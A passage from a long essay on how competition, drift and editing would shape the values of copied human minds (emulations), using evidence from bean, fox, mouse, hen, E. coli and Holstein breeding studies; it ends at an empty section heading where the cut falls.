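| 100 | 50% | 52% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | practically certain | practically certain | practically certain |

Which row applies depends on how firms buy labour. If millions of customers each hire a worker for an hour and judge the result for themselves, N could be in the millions. If they all follow one published ranking of clans, a million orders count as one decision, and an error in the ranking affects all of them.

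The rule also assumes unlimited time. With 1,000 decisions a round and a 1% advantage, the better of two clans that start at equal size is almost sure to win eventually. But a two-year era with monthly doublings has only 24 rounds. By then, selection would have raised the better clan's share only from 50% to 56%, while luck would typically have moved it eight percentage points up or down. The better clan would be behind in about one case in five.

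Kimura's later paper *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population* argues that random drift can nullify even positive selection, depending on the effective population size. It also recalls J. B. S. Haldane's calculation of the cost of selection. A better variant can spread only as the worse ones die out, and a species with few offspring can't replace many individuals per generation. Haldane concluded that mammals were unlikely to replace one variant with a better one much more often than once every 300 generations. This limit barely applies to emulations, because a firm can make a million copies of the better mind in an afternoon, and when one clan replaces another, every trait on which they differ changes at once.

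Because employers copy whole people, a value that slightly reduces output may also survive without luck. Say the best accountant insists on a long lunch and the second best doesn't. Suppose that, apart from the lunch, her lead averages Hanson's figure of 3% and varies from job to job as the gap between the top two usually does in a large normal sample. A lunch that cut her output by 0.1% would then lose her the job only about 3% of the time, compared with about 28% for a 1% cut and 96% for a 10% cut.

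Editing would remove this protection. If a developer could make a copy of the best accountant that differed only in not wanting lunch, the copy's output would be higher by exactly the amount she loses to lunch, and her lead over the runner-up would no longer matter. The firm would still have to detect the difference, and the number of tasks needed rises with the inverse square of the difference. If detecting a 1% difference in output takes about 14,000 tasks from each version, detecting a 0.1% difference takes about 1.4 million. A value that slightly reduces output is therefore much more likely to be lost once firms can compare edited and unedited versions of the same person on a large scale.

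### Values that can wait

A clan that puts off its poetry until its rivals are gone need not fall behind them. Writers on the far future have made this argument about two civilizations that set out at the same time to settle as many galaxies as they can. One wants to fill them with happy people, and the other only wants to keep spreading. The first can build the same ships as the second, burn the same fuel, and wait to create happy people until it has reached the last galaxy. Its ships must also carry instructions for what to do afterwards, but these might add only a billionth to the data on board, and the lost speed would matter less than chance collisions on the way. The race ends because the expansion of the universe limits how many galaxies anyone can reach, and the first civilization can then use the galaxies it has settled for happy people.

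This requires patience and copies that keep the instructions. Exact copying would give emulations an advantage here over any animal. But competition in a labour market has no end point comparable to settling the last galaxy. Customers can replace a clan within the hour if it stops to listen to music, even after a century of work without a break.

Some values can't be postponed. An auditor who values honesty fails to act on it if she lies to her clients for a century so that she can be honest later. If the most profitable way to run a business is cruel, a clan that hates cruelty loses something by its own standards when it copies its rivals' methods, even if it tries to make up for it later. A clan that wants to look after its template's human children has to pay for their food this year.

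What a clan's rivals value also matters. Two clans that would both prefer shorter hours could agree to limit them, if they could enforce the agreement, but a clan that wants growth for its own sake has no reason to sign. It would also use up resources for a slight gain in speed when a patient rival would rather save them for later. A clan that doesn't mind what its successors value can also gain an advantage by adopting a new training method at once, while a clan that does mind has to check what the method changes.

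Bostrom considers whether people could invest now and enjoy themselves later, and gives three reasons they might not succeed. More powerful rivals might rob them, openly or by influencing the law. Their values might change while they wait. And if a million people want there to be poets in the distant future, each can leave the saving to everyone else, so too few save.

Workers paid near subsistence have a more basic problem, which is that they can save very little. If the wage only just covers the hardware, a clan can keep multiplying indefinitely and never own anything that would let it stop. Being patient preserves the clan's love of music, but the clan can never afford to act on it.

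A small margin changes this more than we might expect, because the economy grows so fast. Assume an emulation works 72 hours a week and keeps 10 cents an hour after paying $1 an hour in costs, so it saves about $370 in a subjective year. Retirement at ordinary human speed, a thousandth of its working speed, would cost about $730 a calendar month at the same price per subjective hour. If investments double every month along with the economy, the returns on about $1,050 would pay for that retirement indefinitely. The emulation could save this much in about three subjective years. At one cent an hour it would need 28, which is still much less than a subjective century of work.

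Hanson also thinks slow retirement would be very cheap, though he expects civilizational instability to limit how long such retirees last. Their share of the economy would still collapse. If a retiree spends all its returns and keeps the same capital while the economy doubles 24 times, its share falls to about one 17-millionth of its starting value. Most workers would never retire as individuals, because short-lived copies end before they can. A copy that ends tonight can only earn a holiday for another member of its clan, so postponing leisure works only if the copy cares about that member's holiday.

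Owners of hardware can reinvest everything while competition is fierce and still have something to spend when it eases. Postponing spending therefore protects the values of investors, including any humans who own part of the new economy, much better than those of workers. It also works better for values about the state of the world, such as wanting poetry to exist, than for values about one's own daily life.

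### How an unused value is lost

Animals lose disused traits for two reasons. Copying errors damage the genes for a trait, and selection no longer removes the damaged versions. An animal may also benefit from losing the trait, because it can use the energy the trait required for something else.

The two causes can act at very different speeds. If copying errors destroy a trait with probability u in each generation, and nothing else affects it, the share of lineages that still have it after t generations is (1 − u)^t. If u is one in 100,000, half the lineages will have lost the trait after about 69,000 generations. If losing the trait also gives a 1% advantage, then once a variant without it exists, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers halves about every 69 generations.

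Emulations could avoid copying errors almost completely. Bostrom points out that a firm could check several times that a copy is identical to the original before running it. Even a trillion verified copies would all keep a useless value, such as a fondness for birdsong, exactly as it was in the original.

Checking the copy doesn't stop a mind from changing while it runs. Bostrom adds that ordinary growth, learning and new ideas could turn someone who cares about more than work into someone who cares only about work. Such changes can accumulate if a firm trains a worker, saves the result as its new master copy, and later trains that copy further. The total change then depends on the number of retrainings between the original scan and the working copy, however many copies the firm makes at each stage. If each retraining randomly strengthens or weakens a liking by a tenth of the standard deviation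 among humans, a hundred retrainings would typically shift it by a full standard deviation.

Shulman proposed short-lived copies to raise output, but they would also prevent this, because a worker that restarts often from the same saved state has no time to change its values. But each new copy lacks whatever the last one learned. For longer jobs, Shulman suggests taking a new snapshot after the worker has learned what it needs, which also preserves any change in its values. Resets should therefore protect values best among workers who do short, self-contained tasks, and least in professions where experience accumulates.

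An archive can bring back lost values as well as lost clans. If every working musician in the emulation economy came to hate music, a firm could load an earlier version of one who loved it, provided someone had kept the file and was now willing to pay for the hardware. The older version may also lack decades of training, so bringing back one mind that holds the value would be much easier than making the value common again.

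The other cause, the benefit of losing a trait that uses resources, still applies to emulations, but removing the trait takes an edit. An emulation that stops using its sense of smell needs no less computing if the computer still has to simulate the cells. An animal can be born with slightly smaller eyes than its parents and save a little energy. Unedited emulations don't vary in this way, so the trait stays unchanged until somebody finds an edit that removes it. The firm can then put the edit into every later copy at once. A value might therefore last the whole era unchanged or disappear within hours, rather than decay slowly over many generations.

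The edit must also save more than the lost output is worth. Suppose a disused part of the brain takes up 1% of the hardware, and removing it lowers the worker's output by 0.5%. If the hardware costs $1 an hour and the work earns $1 an hour, the edit saves one cent an hour and loses half a cent. If the work earns $4, the edit still saves one cent but loses two. A crude edit can therefore be profitable when wages are close to the cost of hardware and lose money when they are well above it.

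The pattern is reversed for habits that waste working time. An hour of prayer costs more when that hour would have earned $4, so an employer gains more by removing the wish to pray. Again, the edit would have to leave useful traits intact, such as the worker's patience or her sense of duty. An edit that stopped her praying by making her indifferent to everything would save the hour but ruin her work for the rest of the day.

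### How much slack there is

Slack, the inefficiency that survives competition, shrinks with every round. Suppose a clan takes a seven-minute tea break in a twelve-hour day, which lowers its output by 1% and its odds against a rival clan by 1% a round. After 24 rounds, its odds would be about 79% (0.99²⁴) of their starting value. If the clan began with half the jobs, it would still have about 44% of them. The table shows the percentage of the original odds that would remain in other cases.

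| Rounds | Value costs 0.1% | Value costs 1% | Value costs 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 98% | 79% | 8% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.003% |
| 400 | 67% | 2% | practically nothing |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | practically nothing |

Given enough time, the tea habit disappears too. A clan that began with half the jobs would have one in 1,000 after about 690 rounds and, in a population of a trillion workers, would be down to its last copy after about 2,750. The habit is therefore almost safe if a round is a doubling of the economy, but would be lost if a round is an hour of work.

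Wages might protect clans in another way. If wages were four times the cost of hardware, the upper end of Hanson's baseline, a clan could apparently waste three quarters of its output and still pay for its hardware.

The factor of four looks more like an upper limit than a forecast of what workers would have left over. In the passage of Hanson's book reprinted at Econlib, wages fall to "near the full cost" of the hardware. In another *Book Review*, the blogger Peter McCluskey asks whether wages would be 50% above subsistence or 1%, and reads Hanson as hinting at 50%. A commenter who appears to be Hanson replied that he should have been clearer and guessed that 10% is typical, with variation between individuals.

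These figures can be consistent, because other costs take up much of the gap between the wage and the cost of an hour's hardware. An emulation that works half its subjective hours has to pay for two hours of hardware for every hour it works. Hanson's wage formula in the io9 interview (also on Gizmodo) also includes training and the payoff needed to attract a competitor. In the Overcoming Bias post, he adds marketing to the fixed costs and says that clans whose members can't hold to a common wage would fail to cover those costs and disappear.

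Hanson thinks the best workers could take an extra 20 minutes to an hour of leisure a day, which is a better guide to what a successful clan could waste. That is about 3–10% of the ten-hour working day he assumes. A clan with a 10% margin over all costs could give up about 9% of its output before it lost money, compared with a third at a 50% margin and 1% at a 1% margin. Hanson's calculation and the reply to McCluskey both suggest that real slack is closer to a tenth of output than to three quarters.

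Whoever controls the surplus decides which values it supports. A commenter on the Overcoming Bias post objected that a clan might not spend its surplus on leisure for its workers, and someone replied, agreeing that it wasn't obvious how clans would spend it. A clan might prefer to train more members or build a monument to its founder. Its workers could then live as if they had no slack, even if the clan were very profitable.

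A clan could also protect its margin by making fewer copies than there is demand for. Shulman argues that a group of copies with stable, shared values could refrain from multiplying and keep the profits from an improvement that only it has. This would work until somebody else found an equally good improvement. A general taboo against copying looks less promising. Some reviewers hoped for high wages, and Hanson replied in *Age of Em Criticism* that taboos against having children did not prevent very low productivity for most of preindustrial history.

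A solvent clan can still shrink as a share of the population. If the tea-drinkers have a 10% margin and spend a tenth of it on tea, they can afford to keep running, but rivals who spend the same money on new copies grow faster. The tea-drinkers therefore become rarer with each round.

Hanson expects that selection, given unlimited time, would change even the form that values take. He argues in *On Evolved Values* that our present values are a mess of habits and desires that we poorly understand, and that a simple, abstract wish for more descendants would guide decisions better in varied and changing environments. After enough selection, our descendants would have this wish and know that they had it. He thinks this would happen even under strict governments and social pressure, because people would then evolve to please the government or the mob as a means of reproducing.

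He allows that many equilibria may be possible, and that in some of them whatever maximizes reproduction may also serve other values. But he doubts that anyone could maintain the right conditions for long. The only solution he sees is to stop evolution or slow it drastically, which would take a strong government over the whole civilization and might lead to slow decay.

Humans are far from such an equilibrium. Bostrom observes that a man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but few men want to. Our desires evolved long before sperm banks or modern contraception existed. He thinks that if society and technology stayed as they are, we would probably evolve a direct wish for offspring or an instinctive dislike of birth control.

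## Laboratory and breeding experiments on the limits of selection

Nobody has watched humans long enough to see whether they would evolve a direct wish for offspring. But biologists have selected beans, foxes, mice, hens and bacteria, in some cases for tens of thousands of generations, and recorded when the change slowed and which other traits changed too.

### Beans: sorting lines that already exist

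The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen worked with princess beans, which fertilize themselves, so all the descendants of one plant inherit practically the same genes. He called these descendants a pure line. A pure line is much like a clan of copies, and a sack of seed from many plants is like an economy with many clans.

According to EBSCO, Johannsen started with 5,000 beans and planted the 25 lightest, the 25 heaviest and 100 of average weight. Selection changed seed weight in this mixed stock. LON-CAPA's *The Behaviour of Genes in Populations* reproduces his figures, in which parent beans of about 0.2 grams had offspring that averaged 0.44 grams and parents of about 0.7 grams had offspring that averaged 0.56 grams, so the offspring differed by about a quarter as much as their parents.

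He then tried the same thing within single lines. The Agricos' *What is Pure Line theory?* gives the results for a line whose beans averaged 0.454 grams. Mother beans of 0.25 to 0.30 grams had offspring that averaged 0.445 grams. Mother beans about twice as heavy had offspring that averaged 0.458 grams, and the offspring of those in between showed no consistent trend in weight.

Johannsen explained both results in *Om Darwinismen, set fra Arvelighedslærens Standpunkt* (1903). Beans within a line vary almost as much as beans in general, because some get more nourishment than others, but they don't pass this difference on. If a breeder picks heavy beans from a mixed sack, many come from heavy lines and some are well-nourished beans from average lines. Each further round of selection removes more of the average lines. Once only the heaviest line is left, there are no inherited differences left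 to select. Johannsen accepted the botanist Hugo de Vries's view that breeders get close to this limit within a few generations.

An employer who made every copy of Carla from the same file would have the same experience. Some copies would have a better week than others because they got easier customers. If the employer picked the best performers and ordered more Carlas from the file, the new copies would be no better than the earlier ones.

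Johannsen could plant a heavy bean but not duplicate it, whereas a firm can copy a successful emulated worker along with everything she learned that week. The firm could also use his method to test whether a good week was luck. It could copy the ten best and ten worst Carlas as they were on Friday evening, give both groups the same customers, and see whether the difference lasted.

### Foxes: a disposition that moved quickly

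The best-known experiment in selecting for a disposition began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev set out to breed tame silver foxes. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, he started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. He bred only the foxes that behaved affectionately towards a human experimenter, for instance by whining and wagging their tails. These were about 5% of the males and 20% of the females in each generation.

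If tameness is normally distributed, the males that bred were about 2.1 standard deviations tamer than average and the females about 1.4, which gives a mean of a little over 1.7. Breeders predict the gain in the next generation by multiplying this mean by the trait's heritability, the share of the variance that parents reliably pass on. If the heritability was a third, the foxes would have gained nearly 0.6 standard deviations per generation and about 3.5 in six generations, ignoring any loss of variance.

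The real foxes changed about that fast. *Fear and Foxes*, a teaching guide to the experiment, reports that some were significantly tamer by the sixth generation. Today's tame foxes seek out people and play with them much as puppies do. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* argues that the change in the first ten generations was too quick to have come from new mutations, so the founders must already have carried the variation.

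Firms that can only copy couldn't repeat this result. The tamest of 130 random foxes would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and a fox farm limited to copying could get no tamer foxes than that one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that breeding can change a disposition a lot from a small stock, but it gives little reason to think employers could get workers much more docile than their most docile template.

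Later critics have questioned how much of his foxes' tameness Belyaev produced. *Being a Dog*, a 2023 review, traces them to Canadian farm foxes that breeders had selected for docility over more than 50 generations. If so, he began with foxes that were partly tame. *Fear and Foxes* points out that this makes the speed of change hard to measure, and that the aggressive foxes in the same research programme might show how quickly tameness can be undone. It also warns that experimenters may have favoured foxes whose looks they liked.

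Accounts differ on whether new foxes joined the tame line. *Geometric morphometric investigation* describes periodic crosses with foxes from other Siberian farms to limit inbreeding, while *Genotyping-By-Sequencing* describes a closed line that now has about 300 breeding animals. If outside foxes did join, some of the later progress may have come from genes that the first 130 foxes lacked.

The earliest templates would also have been through selection before anyone was scanned, because schools and employers would have spent decades promoting some people and discouraging others. Comparing the first emulations with later ones would miss that earlier selection, just as counting only from 1959 would miss the selection on the Canadian farms.

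Selection for tameness seems to have made foxes less afraid of people, as well as better behaved around them. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a 2025 review, describes a comparison between ordinary Finnish farm foxes and the offspring of a line that breeders had selected for tameness over more than 30 generations. The selected foxes were more willing to take food from a person's hand, and had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood both before and after a handler caught them. Crosses between the two types had intermediate results. The groups were small, with fewer than 20 foxes in each. Emulations, unlike foxes, might also guess what such a test was for.

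The foxes are also famous for the physical changes that seemed to accompany tameness. Domestic animals often have shorter snouts than their wild relatives, along with floppy ears and curved tails, and many people took the foxes as proof that selecting for tameness produces these traits. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) rejects that explanation and argues that captivity itself changes which animals manage to breed. Stressed females have fewer and weaker young, so animals that cope well with cages leave more offspring even if no farmer prefers them. The same would happen among emulations if life without a body drove many of them mad, as Dourado expects, even if no manager selected for toughness.

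### Mice: a plateau after about twenty generations

Theodore Garland selected mice for how far they ran voluntarily. This is closer to a worker choosing how hard to work than the fox experiments are, because a fox can't choose its own score in that way.

*Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice* describes the experiment's design. In 1993 the researchers bought 112 male and 112 female mice, let them breed at random for two generations, and divided their descendants into eight closed lines of ten breeding pairs each. They selected for running distance in four lines and used the other four as controls. Each young adult had a running wheel for six days, and only the distance on the last two days counted, because a new object frightens some mice at first. In the selected lines, the male and female that ran furthest in each family of about ten siblings became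 parents.

After roughly twenty generations, the selected mice ran nearly three times as far as the controls. They then stopped improving, although the researchers kept selecting the best runners for dozens more generations.

In *Can a Hybrid Line Break a Selection Limit on Behavioral Evolution*, Hiramatsu, Careau and Garland (2024) describe the most obvious reason for such a plateau, that the useful variation runs out. Selection makes the helpful version of a gene universal in a line, and chance makes other versions universal whether they help or not. In a line of ten pairs, chance could fix many genes this way. Crossing two lines that had both reached a plateau might help if each had kept useful versions that the other had lost, but employers couldn't cross emulated minds such as Ana and Carla.

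A plateau can also occur because the best performers have fewer surviving young, so natural selection offsets the breeder's selection. In August 2026, *Selective Breeding for Voluntary Wheel-Running Behavior in Mice* reported that pairs from the selected lines did not have fewer offspring over their lives or die sooner than control pairs. That makes this explanation less likely, at least for mice in comfortable cages.

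Although the average distance stayed level, *Large changes in detected selection signatures* found that the parts of the genome that seemed to reflect selection were very different well after the limit. An emulation market could look just as settled from outside, with output per hour staying the same for months while one clan replaced another that was equally productive but wanted quite different things.

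The mice may have come to want to run, or they may only have become better at it. *Cerebellum Transcriptome of Mice Bred for High Voluntary Activity* compared gene activity in the brains of selected and control mice from generation 66 and linked the differences to both reward-dependent behaviour and the control of movement. This fits the idea that running had become more rewarding, but the study used only 16 males, from one selected line and one control line, and two separate lines will differ in many ways by chance after 66 generations.

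A labour market also has no equivalent of Garland's rule that every family must supply two parents. The rule slowed the loss of variation by preventing any single family from taking over. Without such a rule, employers would settle on the best available worker sooner, but they would have fewer different minds left in use.

### Hens: the best layers and the best cages

Hens that share a cage can gain by harming each other, unlike mice that run alone on wheels. Hens peck each other, sometimes fatally, and one that drives the others from the food may lay more eggs. *The Impact of Probiotic Bacillus subtilis on Injurious Behavior in Laying Hens* reports that breeders' extreme selection for production has increased aggression and related injuries.

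The geneticist William Muir selected whole families of hens instead of individual birds. He housed the daughters of each father together, nine to a cage, and kept or rejected the family according to how the cage performed. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that 68% of the hens in the selected line died in generation 2 but only 8.8% in generation 6, about the same death rate as among unselected hens caged alone. Muir also found that yearly output rose from 91 to 237 eggs for each hen originally put in a cage, partly because many more hens survived the year.

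How can choosing the best layers give a worse result than choosing the best cages? *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* separates the direct effect of a hen's genes, on her own performance, from their associative effect, on each of her cage mates. If d is the direct effect and a the associative effect, her total effect on a nine-bird cage is

total effect = d + 8a

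Suppose a bullying hen lays 10 more eggs a year than an average hen but makes each of her eight cage mates lay 2 fewer. A farmer who selects individual hens by their egg counts will breed from her, even though she lowers the cage's total by 6 eggs (10 − 16). If all nine hens in a cage take after her, each gains 10 eggs from her own temperament and loses 16 to the other eight, so each lays 6 fewer than an average hen in a cage without bullies. A farmer who compares whole cages will therefore reject the family.

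Muir's control hens were unselected, so his result doesn't directly compare selecting groups with selecting individuals, but experiments on other species do. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* describes how Michael Wade selected flour beetles for larger or smaller populations. Selecting groups worked in both directions, even though he had formed the groups at random, but selecting individuals did not work. Charles Goodnight found the same pattern for leaf area in the small plant *Arabidopsis*.

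So the dispositions that spread among emulations would depend on whose output the employer counts. A firm that copies the salesman with the highest personal sales may fill its offices with people who steal each other's customers. If it copies the team with the highest total sales, thieves do less well, because taking a colleague's customer adds nothing to the team's total. Hanson expects firms to copy whole teams, which is closer to Muir's method than to selecting hens individually. The choice of method matters more if, as he suggests, each social setting would contain only one member of any clan. When a team consists entirely of one clan, that clan bears all the harm a member does to her colleagues, but in a mixed team most of the harm falls on other clans, and her personal record may not show it.

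Another advantage of teams over single minds is that firms can recombine them. A firm can move Ben into Carla's team, though it can't mix their minds. With 1,000 templates, there are more than 10⁴¹ possible teams of twenty different people, so selection among teams could keep producing improvements long after each clan's individual ability was widely known. It couldn't create a temperament that none of the templates had, but it could change which temperaments were common. It might, for example, keep a mediocre accountant employed because everyone gets more done when he is around.

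Muir could easily measure harm by counting dead hens. An emulated worker who quietly discourages her colleagues might do as much damage without producing anything countable.

### *E. coli*: new variants in a single clone

Bacteria resemble emulations in that they copy themselves whole. Occasional copying errors supply new variants, and for emulations the nearest equivalent would be edits.

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* describes how his laboratory moves 1% of each population into a flask of fresh food every day and freezes a sample every 500 generations. Between transfers the bacteria grow back a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings. Frozen bacteria revive when thawed, so the researchers can put descendants and ancestors in the same flask and see which group's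 share grows. By late 2021, according to *The stagnation paradox*, the populations had reached 73,500 generations.

Although the bacteria all came from one strain, they improved steadily. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, compared two descriptions of the improvement. In one, fitness approaches a fixed ceiling. In the other it follows a power law:

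relative fitness = (1 + b × t)^a

The variable t is the number of generations, and a and b are constants that the researchers fit to the data. The curve keeps flattening but has no ceiling. If a is 0.1, each doubling of the elapsed time late in the experiment raises fitness by only about 7%. The researchers had first fitted both curves to 50,000 generations of data. When they added another 10,000, the power law again did better.

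This is the best experimental reason to doubt that the best template would set a permanent limit once firms could edit minds. But the bacteria had a very large supply of new variants, because each flask holds hundreds of millions of cells by the end of the day and testing a mutation takes no extra work. A thousand crude edits to human brains would be a much smaller supply, and a developer might need months of testing to learn whether an edit had damaged a worker's judgement. The bacteria also had over 30 years to evolve, and their later gains were slow.

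"Fitness" in this experiment means success in a shared flask. *The stagnation paradox* emphasizes that the evolved bacteria produce fewer, though larger, cells than their ancestor when each grows alone. They are better at competing with the ancestor for food. An emulated clan might likewise take over a profession by writing better bids for contracts, without serving clients any better than its predecessors did.

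### Competition among improvements

Suppose one bacterium acquires a mutation that helps it take in sugar, and another acquires one that helps it start growing sooner. Mating could put both mutations into one descendant. But if the bacteria only copy themselves, the two families compete, and one useful mutation may disappear because the other was slightly better. Biologists call this clonal interference. *How microscopic epistasis and clonal interference shape the fitness trajectory* explains that it lowers the chance that any one useful mutation takes over, and so slows adaptation.

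*Competition and fixation of cohorts of adaptive mutations under Fisher geometrical model* describes work that tracked 42 mutations through one of Lenski's populations. Families that carried several mutations competed with each other, and the winning set spread through the whole population together rather than one mutation at a time. Such linkage would let a harmless or slightly harmful mutation spread alongside beneficial ones.

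Edits that suited only one mind would cause the same problem. If one edit improved Ben's memory and another improved Carla's concentration, the two clans would have to compete, and the losing clan's improvement would go out of use. If the memory edit also worked on Carla, the firm could apply it to her, whereas the bacteria in Lenski's flasks can't copy a useful mutation from one lineage to another.

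The same population also showed that a successful type need not replace all the others. Some types did better when they were rare, and this influenced which sets of mutations spread. Firms might similarly want an emulated adviser because she thinks differently from everyone else, until they had made so many copies of her that her advice was no longer unusual.

### Losing abilities that nobody needs

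Lenski's flasks contain glucose but not ribose, another sugar. Within 2,000 generations, all 12 populations had lost the ability to live on ribose. His group found that both causes of decay contributed. Mutations that destroyed the ability were unusually common, at about five per 100,000 cells in each generation, and bacteria without it were 1–2% fitter.

Mutation kept producing bacteria without the ability, and selection spread them. Mutation alone would have removed the ability from only about a tenth of the cells in 2,000 generations, and would have taken nearly 14,000 to remove it from half. A family with a 1.5% advantage that starts as five cells in 100,000 becomes half the population after about 670 generations.

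Results from other bacteria are less clear. *Bacillus subtilis* can turn into a spore, a dormant cell that survives conditions that would kill a growing one, but it seldom needs to in a laboratory with plenty of food. *The population genetics of phenotypic deterioration in experimental populations of Bacillus subtilis* (2006) first examined a different ability, growth on a minimal medium where the bacteria have to make most of their own nutrients. Every population lost this ability in both of the environments the researchers tried. Selection explained the pattern of loss in one environment, but the researchers couldn't determine the cause in the other.

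Members of the same group later analysed the loss of sporulation in five populations that had spent about 6,000 generations in the laboratory. In four, the accumulation of random mutations was enough to explain the loss. The researchers found evidence that selection had contributed to the loss in only one population.

Sporulation can decline much faster, however. In *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis*, Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues (2025) repeatedly moved bacteria to fresh food, putting them through cycles of plenty and shortage. Spore production had fallen by the fourth transfer and kept falling until the experiment ended after the eleventh. Separate populations underwent similar genetic and behavioural changes. Random decay would probably have damaged different genes in different flasks, so the similarity points to selection.

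Whether the bacteria were using the ability may explain the difference in speed. In Sagarin's flasks, food ran short and some cells turned into spores, which left them at a disadvantage when fresh food arrived. Cells that always have plenty to eat keep the machinery for making spores but rarely use it, so selection has little to act on. A clerk who interrupts her work to sing is like the cells that turned into spores, and a clerk who loves music but never hears any is like the well-fed cells.

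Unused abilities can also persist. *Rampant loss of social traits during domestication* describes a natural strain of *B. subtilis* that lost several social traits in rich laboratory food but kept the ability to form spores. One mutation changed only how efficiently the strain formed spores under some conditions.

Even an ability that a cell never uses takes a little energy to keep, because the cell must copy the DNA for it at every division. In February 2026, *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* argued that this energy use might be enough to favour bacteria that delete the genes, but concluded that the relative importance of selection and random decay is still unresolved. An emulation's unused sense of smell would also take some computing power to run, but checking each copy for errors would prevent it from being deleted by accident.

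## Clones, narrow founding stocks and disused traits outside the laboratory

The best-documented case of a few founders filling a huge population is that of Holsteins, the black-and-white cows that dominate dairy farming. They now descend largely from a handful of bulls, though nobody planned this. Since the middle of the twentieth century, frozen semen has let dairy farmers breed their cows with bulls that live far away or are dead, and farmers bought the semen of the bulls whose daughters gave the most milk.

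### Two bulls and a breed

*A limited number of Y chromosome lineages* (2015) traces the male lines of North American Holsteins using the pedigrees of 62,897 bulls born between 1950 and 2013. Every Holstein bull now used for insemination in North America descends through the male line from one of two bulls born in 1880. Among bulls of the 2010s, 51.06% descend through a 1960s bull called Elevation, 48.78% through another called Chief, and 0.16% through a third, Ivanhoe Star. The effective number of templates for these shares is 2.0.

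The breed as a whole is more varied than that, because a bull passes on only his Y chromosome nearly whole. Each calf gets half of his other genes, mixed with its mother's. *Whole-genome resequencing of two elite sires for the detection of haplotypes* puts the shares of Chief and his son Mark in current Holstein genomes at about 7% each. *Genomic diversity and population structure analysis of four geographically distinct Holstein cattle* cites effective population sizes of only 49 to 127 in countries including the United States, Canada and Australia.

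Copied minds are more like the Y chromosome than the rest of the genome because they are passed on largely unmixed. If two lawyers were as popular as the Holstein bulls Chief and Elevation, each would supply about half of their profession's values.

### A mutation that came with the milk

Chief was born in 1962. According to Ag Proud's *Genetic mutation from one bull caused loss of 500,000 calves*, he had more than 16,000 daughters, 500,000 granddaughters and 2 million great-granddaughters. He also carried one damaged copy of APAF1, a gene that embryos need to develop. The mutation cuts off more than half of the protein the gene makes. An animal with one damaged copy is healthy, but an embryo with two dies, usually between 60 and 200 days into pregnancy.

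Such a mutation does little harm while it is rare. In the 1980s and 1990s, about 8% of American Holsteins carried it. A carrier bull passes on the damaged copy half the time, and a random cow of that period would have done so 4% of the time, so about 2% of the pregnancies he sired were lost to the mutation. A farmer could easily miss that, and Ag Proud reports that people probably blamed the cow when a pregnancy failed.

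Geneticists later estimated that the mutation had caused about 525,000 failed pregnancies over 35 years, a loss of $420 million at $800 each. They assumed that 4.5% of cattle are carriers, which means the mutation ends about one pregnancy in 2,000, or about 15,000 a year among 30 million cows.

The same geneticists valued the extra milk from Chief's genes at $30 billion. They assumed he contributed about 14% of the breed's genes, twice the share in the earlier genome study. Using 7% would halve the gain to $15 billion, still about 36 times the loss. Even a farmer who knew about the mutation would have done better with Chief than with an average bull.

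This looks like linkage, with a harmful variant spreading because it came with useful ones, but the variant's frequency can't prove that. In Nordic Red cattle, a different deletion also reduces fertility when an animal inherits two copies, and it has stayed common because the deletion itself raises milk yield. An economist who found an odd conviction throughout a successful clan similarly couldn't tell from its frequency whether it had come along with the clan's skill or was part of the reason for the skill.

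### Finding the mutation by looking for missing cows

Geneticists found the defect without examining a single dead embryo. They had genetic data on 58,453 living Holsteins and looked for stretches of DNA that were common but that no animal had inherited from both parents. About 4.5% of the animals carried one copy of a certain stretch of chromosome 5. With random mating, the expected number with two copies is

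58,453 × 0.045² / 4 ≈ 30

There were none. The search found eleven suspect stretches of DNA in three breeds, and breeding records confirmed that five of them harm fertility. Chance or errors in the genetic map may explain the others.

The geneticists traced the stretch on chromosome 5 to Chief. UC Davis reports that its researchers had already sequenced Chief and a son who carried the stretch, and that they then identified the likely mutation in less than 24 hours. A later test of 246,773 Holsteins found 5,299 with one damaged copy of the gene and none with two, although random mating would have produced about 28.

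Once breeders could test for the mutation, it declined quickly. Norman, Null and VanRaden (2022), in *Evidence of selection against recessive defects*, report that carriers fell from 4.3% of US Holsteins in 2011 to 1.0% in 2021, a decline of about 14% a year. Lost pregnancies alone would have reduced the number of carriers by only about 2% per generation. Yet two other Holstein defects became more common over the same decade, one rising from 4.2% to 6.3%. Breeders kept using semen from carrier bulls, though they often passed over sons that tested positive.

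Hoard's Dairyman's *Three “young” bulls* attributes the collapse of Ivanhoe Star's male line largely to two lethal defects that breeders already knew about, which led them to cull many of his male descendants. Chief also carried a lethal defect, but nobody knew about it for almost half a century. The difference between Chief's 49% share of the breed's male lines and Ivanhoe Star's 0.16% thus owes a good deal to which defects people could detect at the time.

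The lost lines may be recoverable. Dechow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstitution and modernization of lost Holstein male lineages*, rebuilt two other lost male lines from gene bank samples. But the sampled bulls lived in the 1950s, so breeders have to cross their descendants with modern cows to catch up on decades of improvement. A clan restored from an old archive would also have to catch up on the improvements made since it was stored.

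Emulations could have faults that, like recessive genes, matter only when two copies come together. Suppose Carla is an excellent auditor who always overlooks one kind of fraud. A colleague from another clan would catch it, but another Carla would not. If Carlas are 8% of auditors and firms pair auditors at random, both members of a pair will be Carlas 0.64% of the time. If Carlas are half of all auditors, this will happen 25% of the time, so pairs will miss the fraud about 39 times as often even though Carla hasn't changed.

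Breeders could keep Chief's contribution to milk yield while removing his mutation, because his descendants inherited different mixtures of his genes. Every copy of Carla has both her skill and her blind spot, but a firm could at least stop pairing one copy with another.

### Copies that are no longer identical

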